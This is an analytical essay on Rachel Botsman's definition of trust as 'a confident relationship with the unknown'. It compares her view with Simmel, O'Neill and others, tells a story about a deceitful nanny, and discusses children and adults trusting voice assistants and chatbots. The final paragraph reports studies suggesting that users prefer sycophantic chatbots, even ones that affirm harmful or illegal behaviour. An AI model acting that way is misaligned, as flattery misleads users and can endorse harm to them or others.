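# Rachel Botsman's definition of trust as "a confident relationship with the unknown"

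## What the definition says and where it comes from

Rachel Botsman defines trust as "a confident relationship with the unknown". She writes and teaches about trust, particularly how technology changes whom and what people trust. In *What's Mine Is Yours* (2010), she predicted the rise of the "sharing economy", in which people rent out spare rooms, cars and skills through online platforms. Saïd Business School's profile *Rachel Botsman* lists an elective called Trust in the Digital Age among her courses for Oxford's MBA students.

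Trust in this sense is a person's belief about someone or something that lets them act with confidence when the outcome is unknown. Botsman has a separate account of trustworthiness, which is whether the babysitter, bank or computer program deserves that trust. She has repeated the phrase in talks and interviews for close to a decade, and at least one academic framework for governing artificial intelligence (AI) uses it. How useful the definition is in that framework depends on what it means, and Botsman's explanations of it are spread across a book, a TED talk and many interviews.

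### Wording and date

Botsman puts the definition by itself at the front of *Who Can You Trust?* (2017), between the dedication and the table of contents, with the question "What is trust?" above the six-word answer. She had already given the definition in a TED talk, which she recorded in June 2016, according to Gorenflo's *Rachel Botsman on How We've Stopped Trusting Institutions and Started Trusting Strangers*. The talk came out on 17 October that year, according to TheTVDB's *We've stopped trusting institutions and started trusting strangers* (2016).

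In the transcript of the talk, in DailyGood's *A World Where We Trust Strangers*, Botsman says "a confident relationship to the unknown", where the book has "with". She said "to" again in an interview for Futures Podcast's *Trust Shift*, around the time the book came out, and the host, Luke Robert Mason, repeated it back to her as "with". Her explanation is the same either way, so the two versions seem to differ only in phrasing. "With" is the wording that lasted, and the one she gave TIME in 2024.

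Botsman told Mason that she arrived at the phrase after reading hundreds of papers that disagree about what trust is. Many of them dealt with people's expectations and how predictable outcomes are. She found vulnerability missing from them, which led her to think about trust and risk together. In Helen Zaltzman's *Trust* (2019), an episode of a podcast about language, Botsman says she saw confidence as central to trust (the English word comes from the Old Norse *traust*, which meant confidence, help or strength). But she thought the definition also needed risk, because "if there is no risk, you don't actually need trust", so she paired confidence with the unknown.

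### From the known to the unknown

Botsman gives her fullest account of how trust works on the Futures Podcast. She says that whenever people are asked to trust another person, a new product or a new place, there is a known state in which they are comfortable and an unknown state in which they are not yet comfortable. The gap between the two is risk. Trust gets people across that gap to try something new, so she calls it the bridge between the known and the unknown.

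Botsman gives hiring a babysitter as an example of a moment when people feel the unknown. The known state is an evening at home with the child, or an evening out while a grandmother minds the child as she has done many times. The unknown state is an evening when someone the parents have met once is alone in the house with their child. The gap between the two is the risk, which runs from a missed bedtime to serious harm. The parents can narrow the gap by telephoning a family the sitter used to work for, or by having the sitter come for an hour while they are in the next room, but they cannot close it, since no check beforehand can show them what will happen that evening. If they still go out and enjoy their dinner, they are relying on a belief that the sitter will look after the child properly, which is trust in Botsman's sense.

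She calls going out that first time a trust leap, which means taking a risk to do something new or to do it in a new way. One of her examples is the first time a person types credit card details into a website. Another is the navy blue second-hand Peugeot she wanted to buy on eBay, until her father pointed out that the seller's name was "Invisible Wizard". The leap is an act that trust makes possible, though the two are easy to confuse because she often talks about both at once. After enough Saturdays, going out is no longer a leap because the sitter is no longer unknown.

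Botsman is less consistent in how she describes trust itself. For Mason, she calls it a bridge, and also a process rather than an attribute. In the TED talk it is a force that pulls a person over the gap. In a later interview with Thought Economics it is a belief, "what we believe about someone or something". These are different kinds of thing. Belief is the easiest to work with, and the other descriptions can be read in relation to it. The parents hold a belief, and that belief gets them out of the front door.

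Botsman told Thought Economics that people do not think about trusting until the uncertainty rises, as when they hire a builder or first let a child walk to school alone. She also claims that the greater the unknown, the more trust a person needs. In TED's *How to trust in times of uncertainty* (2025), she illustrates this with cars. The driver of an ordinary car trusts that it will start and that the indicator will light up. The driver of a car that helps with parking begins to trust its spatial judgement over their own. The passenger in a fully autonomous car needs much more trust, because they have to rely on its decisions in dangerous situations.

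### Local, institutional and distributed trust

Botsman uses the same picture to tell a history of trust in three stages. Until the mid-1800s, she says in the TED talk, trust was mostly local. In a village where everyone knew everyone, a man who failed to repay a loan got a bad name, and nobody would do business with him again. Then people moved to fast-growing cities such as London and San Francisco, where they dealt with large companies where nobody knew them, and they came to trust contracts, regulation, insurance and brands instead, which she calls institutional trust. The third stage, distributed trust, is her term for trust that flows sideways to peers, platforms and programs instead of upwards to institutions. A favourite example is BlaBlaCar, a service that matches drivers with passengers for long journeys. By 2016 more than four million people a month were using it to ride with strangers,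 for an average of 320 kilometres. The older kinds of trust survive next to the newer. In the book Botsman imagines a farming community that settles some matters in the old local way and takes others to the new town court. She does not think that trust as a whole has shrunk, and suggests that, like energy, it cannot be destroyed and only changes form.

Botsman says her comparison of trust with energy began as a hunch. It would be hard to test, because there is no unit for adding up trust in a bank and trust in a driver. Soon after the talk, Gorenflo objected that she had isolated trust from reciprocity and connectedness, which also help people act together, and that technology can weaken trust as well as spread it. Airbnb's profiles and reviews, for instance, had not prevented racism among its users. These objections are to her history of trust, and the definition could still be right even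 if they hold.

The platforms do add to the definition by showing that a single leap can involve several unknowns. Botsman calls this the trust stack. A first-time BlaBlaCar passenger has to trust the idea of sharing a ride with a stranger, then the company, which ought to help if something goes wrong, and then the particular driver. Confidence at one level can make up for a lack of it at another. In the most common case, given in CIPD's *Book review* of *Who Can You Trust?*, people who would not buy directly from a stranger will buy from one through Amazon or eBay.

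### The definitions she rejects

Botsman presents her definition as a break with the academic literature. In her TED talk, she says that most existing definitions come down to an assessment of how likely things are to go right, which makes trust sound rational and predictable. She told TIME that many social scientists see trust as knowing that another person will do what is expected, or knowing how things will turn out. She finds this odd because someone who already knows the outcome doesn't need trust.

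The argument works against anyone who holds that view, but not against the best-known definition in the field. Rousseau, Sitkin and colleagues (1998), in *Not So Different After All*, describe trust as a state of mind in which someone is prepared to "accept vulnerability" because they have positive expectations about what another person intends or will do. Expecting something is different from knowing it. A passenger may expect the 8.15 train to come and still be aware that it might not. The definition also explicitly includes vulnerability, which Botsman says she found missing. Rousseau and colleagues treat perceived risk as a condition of trust, along with interdependence, meaning that one party cannot get what it wants without the other. On their account too, parents who knew how Saturday evening would go would not need to trust the sitter.

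This position was not unusual in 1998. *Not so different after all* aimed to find what scholars from different disciplines already agreed on about trust within and between firms. The reading notes *what is trust* (2011) quote some of the older phrases the paper drew together, including "willingness to be vulnerable", from 1995, and "confident, positive expectations", so even the word "confident" has a precedent. The notes also quote a passage in which Rousseau and colleagues say that trust is an underlying condition that can lead to choices such as taking a risk, but is not itself a behaviour or a choice. This is very close to Botsman's distinction between trust and the trust leap.

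Her complaint is better supported when she directs it at the general trend of research. The abstract of an interview study, *Trust in the face of uncertainty* (2014), reports that contemporary work mostly treats trust as a way of reducing uncertainty through risk assessment and rational calculation. It contrasts this with a view from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that starts from how things are experienced, in which trust is another way of relating to uncertainty and need not reduce it. "A confident relationship with the unknown" comes close to summarizing that second view. Botsman is therefore better understood as taking a side in an existing dispute than as correcting a field that had overlooked uncertainty.

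Botsman's definition still has one real difference from the 1998 definition, which she could emphasise more. Rousseau and colleagues specify another party and base trust on expectations about that party's intentions or behaviour. Botsman's wording includes neither. "The unknown" can be a person, but it can also be a place, a website or a way of travelling. This makes her definition easy to apply to machines, whose intentions are awkward to have expectations about. However, it also leaves out any reason for the confidence.

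### Simmel's version

The German sociologist Georg Simmel had the central idea more than a century before Botsman. In *The Sociology of Secrecy*, Simmel (1906) calls confidence a hypothesis about someone's future conduct that is sure enough to act on, and places it between knowing and not knowing that person. He argues that trust requires some knowledge of the person but is unnecessary when that knowledge is complete.

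Botsman's reply to the social scientists matches the first half of Simmel's claim, that someone who knows everything has no need to trust. Her definition has no counterpart to the second half, that someone who knows nothing has no reasonable basis for trust. This second half conflicts with the rule that more unknown calls for more trust. If Simmel is right, the rule holds only up to a point. Parents who hand their child to a passer-by they know nothing about are not showing great trust, and most people would call them reckless.

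Simmel thought that how much knowledge trust requires depends on the dealings in question. A merchant who sells grain or oil needs to know only whether the buyer can pay. If he takes the same man on as a partner, he must know the man's moral standards, his temperament and whether he is daring or prudent. Simmel thought modern life had made the first kind of case common because traditions, institutions and public opinion had become reliable enough that people could deal with one another knowing only a few external facts about each other. This is close to what Botsman later called institutional trust.

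In a footnote he describes another kind of confidence, which he calls faith. It does not rest on knowledge, and it can persist despite proof that the other person is unworthy. He supposes that it occurs in pure form only in religion, but suspects that ordinary trust contains a trace of it, however well founded that trust may seem. Botsman often speaks of people placing their faith in strangers, and her definition covers both this kind of confidence and the merchant's without distinguishing between them.

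### Does the wording pick out trust?

The rule of proportion is a claim about how much trust a situation requires, not how much people will give or how much the other party deserves. Suppose one couple checks a sitter's references and another doesn't. The second couple faces the larger unknown, so Botsman's rule correctly implies that they need more trust. But they should call the references rather than try to trust the sitter more.

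The amount of trust needed also seems to depend on more than the size of the unknown. In a 2017 talk, reported in Nordic Business Forum's *An Economy of Trust*, Botsman remarked that it takes more trust to be an Airbnb host than a guest. Host and guest are equally strangers to each other, but the host presumably has more to lose, having put up a home. Her account of the gap can accommodate this, because risk normally covers how bad an outcome would be as well as how uncertain it is, but the definition itself mentions only the uncertainty.

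The definition is harder to apply to the people whom everyone trusts most, such as the spouses, friends, children and colleagues with whom Thomas Simpson's philosophical study *The Value of Trust* (2023) begins. These people are not unknown in the ordinary sense. Botsman could answer that even a spouse of thirty years may do something unforeseen tomorrow, but that answer relies on only one of the two senses in which she uses "unknown". Sometimes she means unfamiliar, as when she asks the TED audience to imagine someone they have just met or a place they have never been. At other times she means that the outcome is open, as when she tells Zaltzman that people trust where they do not know how things will work out. A new sitter is unknown in both senses and a spouse only in the second. The history of distributed trust is about the unfamiliar, while the argument against the social scientists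 depends only on the outcome being open.

The definition also has to distinguish trust from similar attitudes. It separates trust from hope well enough, since someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win but is not confident of it, and so does not trust. It also excludes some cases of reliance. A nurse with a night shift and only one sitter to call may rely on that sitter while worrying until morning. Confident reliance is harder to separate from trust. Many philosophers would say that people merely rely on a ladder, because it can fail them but cannot betray them, whereas Botsman readily says that she trusts her car's indicator to light up. Habit poses a different problem. If trust is mostly unconscious, as she holds, then a commuter who boards the same train every day without a thought must count as trusting, but it is a stretch to say that someone has a confident relationship with an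 unknown they have not noticed.

Of these cases, recklessness is the biggest problem for the definition. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend, certain that nothing is coming, has a confident relationship with the unknown. So does a gambler who is sure the next number will be red, yet neither is obviously trusting anyone.

The best defence of the definition is that Botsman, who calls it a lens, never set out to give necessary and sufficient conditions for trust, meaning features that every case of trust has and nothing else has. When Mason asked why it was the most useful definition, she talked about progress and innovation, and about what organisations need if they want people to try new things. On this reading, she is describing what trust does, which is to let people act before they know how things will turn out. That description can be right even if other things sometimes do the same.

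That seems to describe her intentions correctly, and it answers the quibbles about commuters and ladders, but it helps less with the driver on the bend. Recklessness, like trust, leads people to act despite what they don't know, and the two can feel exactly alike. A parent with only the definition to go on could not tell whether the family was going out on Saturday night because of trust or recklessness. To find out, the parent would have to look at the sitter rather than at their own confidence.

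## The nanny with good references, and how trust differs from trustworthiness

When Botsman was five, her parents hired a nanny called Doris, who had good references. Doris turned up in a navy uniform with a bonnet, wore large steel-rimmed glasses and played the tambourine. Botsman's father thought her bland, which he took to be a good sign in a nanny. Botsman tells the story in the audiobook chapter that closes the Revisionist History podcast episode *How to Trust and Be Trusted with Rachel Botsman* (2025).

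Doris once asked for a weekend off to go to her uncle Charlie's funeral. When Botsman's father rang Doris's mother to offer condolences, she told him that Charlie was fine. The family still took Doris on holiday. Botsman's father later searched her room and found a bag of money under the bed, much of it in the currencies of countries he had visited for work. Doris said she had found it under a tree in the park. When he found more, she said she had gone back to the same tree. He threw her out and called the police only when his car disappeared, and then he sat guard at the front door with a baseball bat.

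Doris had stolen from the family, forged his signature to get a car loan and run a drugs ring. Botsman explains in Stefanoff's *Who Do We Trust Online?* that Doris's references were fake. Doris also had a criminal record and did not work for the Salvation Army, although she had the bonnet and tambourine.

By Botsman's definition, her parents trusted Doris, because they were confident in her and left their children with her without knowing what she would do. Their trust was real, but Doris did not deserve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. Botsman calls the person who decides whether to trust the "trust giver" and the other person the "trust receiver". Trust belongs to the giver and trustworthiness to the receiver, so either can exist without the other. An honest new sitter whom nobody will hire is trustworthy but not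 trusted. Legal Business's summary of Botsman's view mentions that people can also judge someone trustworthy without trusting them yet.

Botsman told Stefanoff that her parents thought they had enough information about Doris, and that "the illusion of information can be far more dangerous than ignorance". Parents who know nothing about a sitter will probably look for information, whereas parents with references feel they have already done so. The uniform probably had a similar effect. Botsman said to Thought Economics that when someone seems familiar, the unknown feels smaller and people believe they need less trust. Her parents faced a large unknown that felt small. Her rule that a greater unknown calls for more trust therefore needs to refer to what people actually don't know, since they may not know how much that is.

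### The four traits

Botsman lists four traits that make someone trustworthy. Competence is the skill to do the job, which for a sitter includes settling a crying toddler and knowing what to do if he chokes. Reliability means keeping promises, so a reliable sitter is there at seven every Saturday. Integrity covers honesty and motives, such as whether the sitter admits breaking a vase. Benevolence means caring how things go for the other person. Botsman groups competence and reliability as capability, and integrity and benevolence as character.

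Doris seems to have been capable. Stefanoff calls her competent and reliable, and the parents could see whether she turned up and whether the children had eaten. Her character was harder for them to judge because it showed mainly when they were out. Botsman and her eight-year-old brother noticed that Doris behaved differently in front of their parents, so the children were best placed to assess her.

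The traits also have to suit the task. Botsman says "Do I trust you to do X?" is a better question than "Do I trust you?", since people can trust her to answer interview questions but should not let her drive a lorry. The task matters most clearly for competence. Dishonesty is more likely to carry over between tasks. Doris, for example, lied about a funeral, a bag of money and a signature.

Botsman's list varies. It includes benevolence in the version she gave Stefanoff in about 2018 and in The People Space's *You can't build trust through transparency*. In an interview with Accounting and Business (2019), she listed empathy instead of benevolence, and instead of reliability she listed "responsiveness", which she explained as respect for people's time. By the time she spoke to Thought Economics, she had gone back to reliability but kept empathy. She doesn't explain the changes in any of these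 interviews.

Responsiveness is a narrower trait than reliability. A sitter can answer every message within a minute and still cancel on Saturday afternoon, leaving the parents unable to go out.

The change from benevolence to empathy matters more. Benevolence is wanting things to go well for someone, while empathy is understanding what they feel, and perhaps feeling it too. A brusque surgeon may care a great deal about her patients' recovery without noticing that they are frightened. A con artist has to read people well to rob them. If the list is meant to describe what makes someone trustworthy, benevolence is the better choice.

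Botsman may not mean the two to be so different. She told *Accounting and Business* that empathy is a feeling that an organisation cares, understands where people are coming from and respects their views. The caring she describes is benevolence. But the feeling is the customer's, and a company can produce it with a well-written letter. Described this way, empathy is partly a cause of trust and only partly a reason to think the trust is deserved.

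Her account of integrity varies too. For Stefanoff, integrity meant that a person is honest. In 2019 it meant that a company's intentions align with its customers' best interests. A car salesman who admits that he earns more from selling the pricier model is honest, but his interests differ from the buyer's. The 2019 definition is close to benevolence, so good intentions stayed on the list after the word "benevolence" was gone.

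Most of this list is older than Botsman's work. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) proposed that people judge someone's trustworthiness by ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular area. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any selfish motive, and integrity is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable. They also distinguished these qualities from trust itself. Three of Botsman's traits closely match theirs, and she mainly adds plainer wording and the grouping into capability and character.

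The lists differ on reliability. Mayer and his colleagues treat consistent behaviour and keeping one's word as evidence of integrity, but Botsman puts reliability under capability. Each arrangement suits some cases. A sitter who keeps cancelling because she muddles her diary has a problem with capability, while one who cancels whenever another family offers more money has a problem with character. Either way the parents have to stay at home, and they can't tell from the cancellation alone which problem the sitter has.

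### Earning trust and repairing it

Botsman dislikes the phrase "building trust". Trust is a belief that someone else holds, so a company cannot produce it with a product or an advertising campaign. "I have to give you my trust, you have to earn it," she told Accounting and Business. In TED's *How to trust in times of uncertainty (w/ Rachel Botsman)* (2025), she says that asking how to build trust is a "power over" way of thinking, because people who ask it usually want something from someone else. They can, however, work on their own behaviour. She recommends consistency, and says people earn trust in small moments more than in grand gestures.

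This is good advice for anyone who wants to be trusted, but Doris gained trust without earning it, through what Botsman calls trust signals. These are small clues, such as clothes, voice and manner, that people use to decide whether to trust someone. So when Botsman says that trust is earned, she is describing how people ought to gain it, though they often gain it in other ways. In research by Roderick Kramer of Stanford, which Botsman cites in the audiobook, eight in ten executives said they had been burned at least once by trusting the wrong person.

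Botsman thinks failures of character do more lasting damage than failures of capability. Her example of the latter is Samsung's Galaxy Note 7, a phone that overheated. Samsung explained what was wrong and fixed it. A company can correct such failures with training or a better product. Failures of integrity are the hardest to repair, when people no longer believe that a friend's or a company's motives fit with their interests. She adds that companies in this position tend to claim the problem is capability and promise to fix the system.

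We can also expect this difference because people usually repair trust with explanations, apologies and promises, which work only if the listener thinks the speaker is honest. A sitter who once panicked over a nosebleed can say that she has since taken a first-aid course, and the parents can believe her. After Uncle Charlie, Doris could say little about the money that would help her, because her honesty was in doubt.

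Botsman supports the claim with examples rather than data, and it probably has exceptions. Few people would go back to a surgeon who had operated on the wrong knee, however honest the apology. People's behaviour is also a poor guide to whether their trust has recovered. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy harvested Facebook users' data, Botsman told Stefanoff that scandals rarely change what customers do and that Facebook's share price had reached a record high. Some users may have forgiven the company, but others may have stopped trusting it and stayed because leaving was a nuisance.

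### O'Neill on well-placed trust

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since the early 2000s that people worry too much about trust and too little about trustworthiness. She made the case in the BBC's Reith Lectures, excerpted in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002). Journalists and sociologists were then reporting a crisis of public trust, based mostly on opinion polls. O'Neill replied that people who tell pollsters they don't trust the police still call them when there is trouble, and those who say they don't trust hospital consultants are cross when their operations are late. She thought what people do when they have a choice was better evidence of trust than what they say.

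In her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill goes on to call increasing trust in society "a stupid aim". The people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. She instead argues for "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust", which means trusting people who deserve it and refusing to trust those who don't. To tell them apart, she suggests asking whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. She would trust a certain teacher to teach a class to read, but not to drive the school minibus. She has competent, honest friends whom she wouldn't trust to post a letter, because they forget things.

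People need usable evidence to judge trustworthiness. O'Neill's example is a shop that lets her return socks without asking why. She takes the shop's willingness to make itself vulnerable to her as good evidence that it is trustworthy. A shop that sold bad socks would lose money on such a policy, so it would have a reason not to offer one. Fake references, by contrast, are easy for Doris to provide.

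More monitoring does not always produce better evidence. A midwife told O'Neill that the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby. In the Reith Lectures, O'Neill complains that officials choose performance indicators because they are easy to measure, and that schools respond by picking easier exams. She would rather have professionals give an account of their work to independent people with the time and experience to judge it.

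O'Neill's tests match three of Botsman's traits, if integrity means honesty. They leave out benevolence, which matters more when a task depends more on the other person's discretion. It doesn't matter for buying socks, but it matters more for hiring a nanny. A nanny who was skilled, punctual and truthful but indifferent to children would do everything the parents had asked, and parents can't think of everything beforehand. Simmel's merchant likewise needed to know more about a partner than about a buyer.

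The honesty test is also the hardest to apply. O'Neill jokes that she doesn't think she has many friends who are competent and reliable but extremely dishonest, and that if she does, she hasn't noticed yet. Doris was that sort of person, and her employers acted only after a car went missing.

### A parallel, with a disagreement about polls

Botsman and O'Neill make similar points in several places. When people talk about whom to trust, both ask "To do what?" Botsman's objection to "building" trust is also close to O'Neill's objection to "rebuilding" it. O'Neill argues that people can't rebuild what others gave them and can only give others a basis for trusting them again.

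Botsman's points resemble O'Neill's, but without a citation, the likeness doesn't establish that she borrowed them. In the audiobook chapter about Doris, she credits others, including the psychologist Maria Konnikova and the social scientist Diego Gambetta. She does not mention O'Neill there or in the interviews where she lists the traits. Competence and honesty are also obvious things to look for.

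Botsman and O'Neill also disagree about whether the crisis of trust is real. O'Neill called "loss of trust" a cliché in 2002. In *Who Can You Trust?*, Botsman calls it both a mantra and a real crisis, and she relies on the kind of polls O'Neill distrusts. She reports that Americans' average confidence in fourteen institutions had fallen to 32 per cent by 2016, and that the share of Britons who trusted the clergy to tell the truth had dropped 18 points since 1983. O'Neill said in 2013 that the polls had hardly changed in twenty years, with judges and nurses still near the top and politicians and journalists near the bottom. The clergy's fall counts against that as a general claim, but it doesn't answer her main objection, that a question about trust in a whole profession has no sensible answer. In Reisz's *Onora O'Neill* (2020), however, she says there is probably more evidence of a crisis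 than in 2002, because so much communication now passes through digital intermediaries.

### Evidence and the unknown

Botsman says trust begins where knowledge ends. O'Neill asks people to look for evidence before they trust, but she also says in the Reith Lectures that people need trust because all guarantees are incomplete, and that "where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust". Botsman made the same argument against the social scientists more than a decade later.

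O'Neill's and Botsman's views are compatible if the evidence is about the person and the unknown is the outcome. After O'Neill's checks, parents know more about a sitter but still don't know how Saturday will go, and for Botsman that uncertainty is enough to make trust necessary.

Botsman's definition works for a well-chosen sitter but not for Doris. Most of what her parents didn't know was about Doris herself, and they could have found much of it out. The definition doesn't distinguish this kind of ignorance from ignorance of the future. O'Neill would have told them to find out as much as they could about Doris before accepting what they couldn't know about the future.

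Botsman and O'Neill also disagree somewhat about what to do once trust has been given. Botsman told her podcast host, Malcolm Gladwell, that if she really trusted him she wouldn't need to know his reasons for inviting her. She says a manager who constantly checks on someone working from home is exercising control, not trust. O'Neill describes people starting with a little trust, "which we then revise, extend or reduce as we observe and check performance". The difference may be one of degree, since Botsman approves of the motto "trust, but verify", and O'Neill thinks heavy monitoring does harm. But the story of Doris favours O'Neill. A check at the start would have exposed the references, but a better forger might have passed it. The lie about Uncle Charlie was discovered only because Botsman's father made a telephone call after he had hired Doris.

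Botsman's father had already realised that "all was not well", but he told her that he kept Doris on because it was convenient. It is not clear that he still trusted Doris. He can hardly have had the confidence that Botsman's definition requires. O'Neill, however, judges trust by what people do when they have alternatives, and by that standard he did still trust Doris, because he could have found another nanny. Botsman's definition seems closer to the truth, because a busy parent can keep relying on someone they suspect, and Botsman herself says that convenience often trumps trust.

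In the early weeks, before the funeral, the parents have no such doubt. Their trust fits Botsman's definition as well as trust in an honest nanny would, so she has to rely on the four traits to distinguish whom to trust. Judging those traits takes evidence, and without it people can be persuaded by a uniform. In the audiobook she recommends a "trust pause" before important decisions so that people can consider their reasons for trusting, which her definition leaves out. They ask where their confidence is coming from, whether the other person merely seems familiar, and what information they still need.

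Botsman's father did not become more suspicious after Doris. He told his daughter that he had gained more by trusting people than he would have by constantly being on guard. He may well be right about his life as a whole, and O'Neill accepts that even careful people will sometimes trust the wrong person. But being trusting can do more good than harm on average and still be a poor way to choose who looks after a five-year-old.

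## A child and a voice assistant, and what Botsman says about trusting AI

In 2017, Botsman put an Amazon Echo, a speaker with a voice assistant called Alexa, in front of her three-year-old daughter and told her she could ask it anything. Botsman described the next few days in an essay for the New York Times, which Gulf News also ran under the title *Co-parenting with Alexa the robot*.

The girl began by asking Alexa whether it would rain. Within an hour she had it playing songs from the film *Sing* and asked it what brown horses eat. She told it to shut up, then looked sheepish and asked her mother whether it was all right to be rude to Alexa. The next morning she said hello to Alexa before she greeted anyone else. Soon she was telling it to buy blueberries, with no idea that a shop ran Alexa. On the third day she asked it what she should do that day, and before long asked whether to wear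 her pink dress or her sparkly one.

Botsman put the speaker in the closet. Her daughter had trusted it quickly, and little prevented a child from doing so or helped her judge its advice. Botsman also saw it as her own job to help her daughter learn to make decisions.

This example covers one child over a few days, and Botsman doesn't report what Alexa said about the dress or whether her daughter wore it. Small children also ask dolls questions. Botsman also cites a study from the MIT Media Lab in which 27 children aged three to ten played with Alexa and other talking devices. Almost 80 per cent thought Alexa would always tell the truth. The sample is small, but that belief is better evidence of trust than a question about a dress.

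The girl was confident, and much was unknown to her, including that Amazon existed, but she didn't know she was missing anything. In the Reith Lectures, O'Neill says the aim is to place trust not blindly, "as small children do, but with good judgement". Botsman's definition covers both blind and well-judged trust, so her worry about Alexa must rest on something other than the definition.

### From doing to deciding

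Botsman's general lesson from the experiment is that people now trust machines to decide what to do and when to do it. For generations, they had trusted a washing machine only to clean clothes, or a cash machine only to dispense money. She expected her children's generation to take advice from machines on presents, moods and even whom to date, and to face the question "Do we trust them too much?"

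The line between doing and deciding is blurry. A cash machine already decides, in a way, whether to hand over the money, and Botsman said on the Futures Podcast that people let Netflix choose their programmes without noticing that they are trusting an algorithm. The bigger change is that results become harder to check. Anyone can see whether a shirt came out clean, but there is no similar check on whether the pink dress was the right choice, so it matters more whose interests the advice serves. Botsman said on the podcast that once machines make decisions, people have to trust the intentions behind those decisions, and that intentions are hard to assess.

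Botsman's example in the essay is the Echo Look, a $199 device with a camera that Amazon unveiled in April 2017. It rated which of two outfits was better. Amazon also sells clothes, some under its own labels, so it stood to gain if the device left customers wanting something new. Botsman describes Alexa as "a corporate algorithm in a black box."

The intentions in question are therefore the company's. Botsman makes the same point about self-driving cars. She describes MIT research in which people said others should choose a car that makes the rational choice in an unavoidable crash, but preferred that their own car always protect its driver. A passenger has to trust the manufacturer not to program the car in whatever way sells best.

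L. M. Sacasas, who writes about technology and culture, responded to the essay in The Frailest Thing's *Growing Up with AI*. He quoted the philosopher Mark White, who feared that children with too much faith in machines would give up their autonomy and lose some of their individuality. Sacasas was wary of putting it that way, because nobody forms an identity in isolation from other people and from tools. He asked more specific questions, such as which conversations an assistant would displace and whether parents would leave some of their caring to it. He suspected that getting instant answers to simple questions, which assistants are good at providing, might be bad for a child's development, and that children most need the things assistants do badly. He wanted to shift the burden of proof, so that people would have to justify giving a technology a place in children's lives.

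Sacasas offers questions more than evidence, but most of them would still matter if Alexa were perfectly honest and always right. A child who gets excellent advice every morning about what to wear still doesn't learn to choose. Botsman's last reason for putting the speaker away, that it was her job to teach her daughter to decide, raises the same concern, which the ideas of trust and trustworthiness don't fully cover.

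### "To do what?"

By 2024, adults faced the same problem with chatbots such as ChatGPT. Botsman told TIME that year that her usual question, "to do what?", also applies to AI, because trusting it in education differs from trusting it in healthcare. She gave the example of trusting it for input and information but not yet for decisions about her health or money.

That is a sensible rule, but information easily turns into a decision. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether a mole looks dangerous, and it says no. He asked only for information, but if he then doesn't see a doctor, the chatbot has in effect made the decision. Botsman had already raised a version of this problem on the Futures Podcast. Companies that used software to screen job applicants insisted that a person must also look at the scorecard. She asked how anyone could enforce that, since recruiters and doctors naturally want to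 work faster.

Botsman again recommends a trust pause. She told TIME that business leaders' hesitation over AI was good for trust because it created one. In Masters of Scale's *Build stronger trust on your teams*, she says that most entrepreneurs talk instead about removing friction. A smart speaker has very little friction if a child who can't read can use it to try to order blueberries.

A pause helps only if people use it to find something out. Botsman says in the same interview that she injured herself following the advice of running influencers, despite knowing the subject of trust "inside and out". Someone who pauses over a chatbot's medical answer may have no way to check it except by seeing the doctor they were hoping to avoid. A three-year-old won't pause, so the girl's mother had to do it for her.

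Botsman also asks people to separate trust from convenience. She told Creator Science, a podcast for people who publish online, that she has audiences at her talks clap for the brand they trust most. Many clap for Amazon, and when she asks why, they say that their orders arrive the next day. She replies, "Was that convenience or is that trust?" The same people don't trust Amazon to treat its employees well or to pay its fair share of tax.

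Customers want convenience and trust Amazon to provide it, so the two aren't really alternatives. But her follow-up questions show how narrow that trust is. Believing a parcel will arrive tomorrow is no reason to let the same company's speaker advise a child. Convenience also makes it hard to tell how far people trust chatbots, since someone may use one every day for its speed and still doubt half of what it says.

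When Jeff Berman, the host of Masters of Scale, asked Botsman what she would tell an AI company that wanted its customers' trust, she said she would start by telling it that "too much trust is the problem". The company should then compare how much people trust its product for each use with how much trust it deserves. If a system reads X-rays well and doctors ignore it, the company has a design problem. If people rely on a system for something it does badly, the company should find a way to stop them. Automation researchers call the goal calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how trustworthy a system is for a given task.

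She would also ask where the company's interests differ from those of its users and of the people whose work it draws on. Her example of an unresolved conflict is AI companies' treatment of artists' and authors' copyright. As with Doris, this advice depends on her account of trustworthiness rather than her definition of trust, which also fits misplaced trust.

### Sympathy from a machine

Botsman has added a fourth stage to her history of trust. In *The vital role trust will play in the AI-powered future of work*, posted on LinkedIn in or before December 2024, she calls this stage "autosapient trust" and says it will flow through an AI agent. She told Berman that the name was provisional and that people now trust a thing the same way they trust a person.

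"Through" describes the Alexa case well, because the girl's order for blueberries went through the speaker to Amazon. That is also a reason not to trust the speaker like a person. The security expert Bruce Schneier similarly argued, in an essay that Willison (2023) summarises, that people are inclined to trust chatbots because they imitate humans, which leaves users exposed to any bias that a company builds in for profit. He proposed publicly funded models that would be politically accountable.

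Botsman had wanted to believe that AI wasn't capable of empathy, but by March 2025 she was rethinking this, as she said in her TED podcast interview. An AI system can detect anxiety in a medical question and adjust the wording of its answer. In her view it can't feel anything, but she had come to see that as a strength, because doctors and therapists burn out partly from absorbing other people's distress. If AI recognised and responded to patients' feelings, staff would have more time for the care that needs a person. The host, Chris Duffy, was hesitant, and compared it to talking to someone who says all the right things but may have got them from a pamphlet on good listening.

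That August, Botsman (2025) asked readers of her newsletter how AI was affecting their thinking, and offered prompts for a "self-audit". In an interview with Thought Economics, probably later that year, she sounded more worried about sympathy itself. She said trust between people grows through "vulnerability loops". One person risks telling another something private. The other notices, treats it with care and perhaps shares something in return, which strengthens the bond. AI tools are very good at copying this, because they respond to a disclosure at once with sympathy and validation. People turn to them for an exchange that they don't practise enough with one another.

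A friend who answers a confession with one of her own reveals something that could hurt her, so the other person learns a little about how far she can be trusted. A chatbot can imitate her sympathy, but it risks nothing by doing so and will be sympathetic to anyone. Its sympathy is a trust signal, like Doris's uniform, and the user learns almost nothing from it about whether the system's advice is any good or what the company will do with the confession.

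Companies also have a commercial reason to provide this signal. Van Wyk (2026) reports in *Advisor, confidant and friend (without benefits)* that people are asking chatbots for guidance on life and relationships. Studies suggest that most prefer an agreeable or even sycophantic chatbot, including when it affirms harmful or illegal behaviour. A chatbot that tells a man he was right to read his girlfriend's diary may please him more than a friend who tells him to apologise.

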